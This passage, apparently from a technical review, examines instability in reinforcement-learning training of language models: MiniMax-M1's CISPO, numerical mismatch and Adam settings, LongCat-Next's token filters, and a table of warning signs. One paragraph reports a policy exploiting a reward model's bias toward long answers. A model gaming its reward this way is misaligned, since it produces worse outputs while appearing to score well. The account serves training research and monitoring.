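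CISPO corrects for old data without limiting how far the policy moves, and MiniMax says it abandoned the trust region. In a comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO beat GRPO and matched DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper clip bound, in half as many steps. This is evidence that a run can be stable without a trust region. V-trace, which weights updates in a similar way, did badly in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments, but those agents took more gradient steps per batch.

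Numerical errors also kept the reward from rising, because the sampler and the trainer computed different probabilities for the same tokens. MiniMax examined the network layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. Computing that layer in FP32 raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to about 0.99. It stayed stable throughout training, and the reward rose. Smaller models with a conventional design had not shown the problem.

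This case shows that mismatch can block learning as well as cause collapse. Large ratios for rare tokens hardly affect the correlation, so the mismatch could have become harmful even while the correlation stayed stable.

MiniMax also had trouble with the tiny constant in Adam's denominator, which is usually $10^{-8}$. Most gradients in this run were smaller than $10^{-14}$. With a steady gradient of $10^{-14}$, the usual constant shrinks the step to about a millionth of the learning rate, which is far too short. MiniMax chose $10^{-15}$, which gives a step of 91% of the learning rate. The company warns that unsuitable Adam settings can keep training from converging.

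### Garbled text in longer responses

MiniMax then raised the maximum response length in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in each stage, the ends of responses became garbled and perplexity rose. The researchers say that unsuccessful responses grew longer much faster than successful ones. Suppose a group has four correct responses of 10,000 tokens and four wrong ones of 40,000, with advantages of +1 and −1. If every token counts equally, 80% of the token updates push probabilities down, including all those beyond token 10,000.

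MiniMax responded by stopping generation when it became repetitive, changing how the loss averages over responses and tokens, and lowering both CISPO's upper limit and the cap on the gradient's size. Generation stopped after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99. MiniMax had already found that long repetitive responses produced large gradients that threatened stability.

The first two measures address the data imbalance, while the third limits the updates. Since MiniMax introduced all three together, their success supports both explanations but doesn't show which is stronger. It also shows that CISPO still needed limits on its updates, even without a trust region.

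MiniMax treated over-optimisation as a separate problem. On tasks scored by a reward model, that model favoured long answers regardless of quality, and improving it before training often did not stop the policy from exploiting this bias. MiniMax therefore monitored response length during training and recalibrated the reward model when responses grew longer without getting better.

### A few mismatched tokens in LongCat-Next

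*LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, traces a collapse to individual tokens. Meituan's researchers used GRPO to train a model to answer questions about images. As training went on, the policy's entropy and the mismatch between sampler and trainer rose together, and the responses filled with garbled tokens. The size of the gradient also surged, and the reward eventually fell.

In many of the failing responses, only one or a few tokens had a severe mismatch. The sampler might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01. For the other tokens, the average difference was around 0.001. The rest of the response had to continue from a token that was very unlikely under the trainer. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which training on such responses makes the garbled tokens more likely, so more of them appear in the next batch.

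Truncated importance sampling and another correction based on importance weights each delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. This may be because they almost remove the update from the mismatched token, which gets a weight of 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, but not the updates from the tokens after it. Those tokens have nearly the same probability in both programs, so their weights stay close to 1 and the policy still learns from a text that has gone wrong. Tian and colleagues had found the same pattern with stale data.

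Averaging over the response can also hide the problem. A single token with a ratio of 0.025 lowers the geometric mean by 0.4% in a 1,000-token response and by 0.02% in a 20,000-token one, a change within GSPO's clip range. The Qwen team suggested that GSPO should tolerate numerical differences well because it ignores individual tokens, but ignoring them also makes it less able to detect a single bad one.

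Meituan's solution was to discard the entire response if the two programs' probabilities for any token differed by more than a threshold $\delta$:

$$\max_t \big|\pi_{\text{sampler}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{trainer}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big| > \delta.$$

A second filter discarded responses whose entropy was unusually high for their batch. With these filters, the garbled responses no longer entered training, and the collapse stopped. The first filter measures the difference between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities instead of their ratio, so it ignores a token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01, even though they differ by a factor of 100. It targets tokens that were likely under the sampler but not under the trainer.

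This supports the view that bad data drove the collapse, because the filters changed which responses the model learned from but not the step limit. However, discarding responses can also make updates smaller, and unlike Liang and colleagues, Meituan did not report a comparison with random removal. The final method uses both filters, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The researchers also do not name the model behind the collapse curves, and their main reinforcement learning results come from a version built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

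### Warning signs during training

Zheng and colleagues concluded from the Chinese dialogue model that reward and training loss are poor indicators of stability, and recommended tracking perplexity, response length and the KL divergence from the starting model. The later reports add warning signs based on individual tokens and on the gap between sampler and trainer. Most of these signs can move in either direction. Perplexity fell in the over-optimised dialogue model but rose when MiniMax's responses became garbled, so a change from the run's usual level is more informative than a fixed threshold. The clearest cases involving effective sample size and critic error come from controlled experiments.

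| Sign | What it can detect | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or perplexity | garbled text if it rises, fixed patterns if it falls | rose in *LongCat-Next* and *MiniMax-M1*; fell in Zheng and colleagues (2023) |
| Response length | a reward model that favours long answers, or a biased critic | grew in Zheng and colleagues (2023); shrank in Yuan and colleagues' PPO runs |
| Gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) | updates dominated by a few abnormal responses | surged in *LongCat-Next*; large for repetitive responses in *MiniMax-M1* |
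| KL divergence from the starting model | total drift, including over-optimisation | changed markedly in Zheng and colleagues (2023) |
| KL divergence between sampler and trainer | stale weights or numerical mismatch | rose sharply in Huang and colleagues' runs with stale data |
| Largest ratio or probability gap for one token | extreme tokens that averages hide | gaps above 0.4 in *LongCat-Next* |
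| Effective sample size | old data that no longer represent the policy | fell before the reward did in Huang and colleagues' runs |
| Critic error | advantages of the wrong size or sign | appeared about 30 rounds before the collapse in Sandhu and Parr's grid world |
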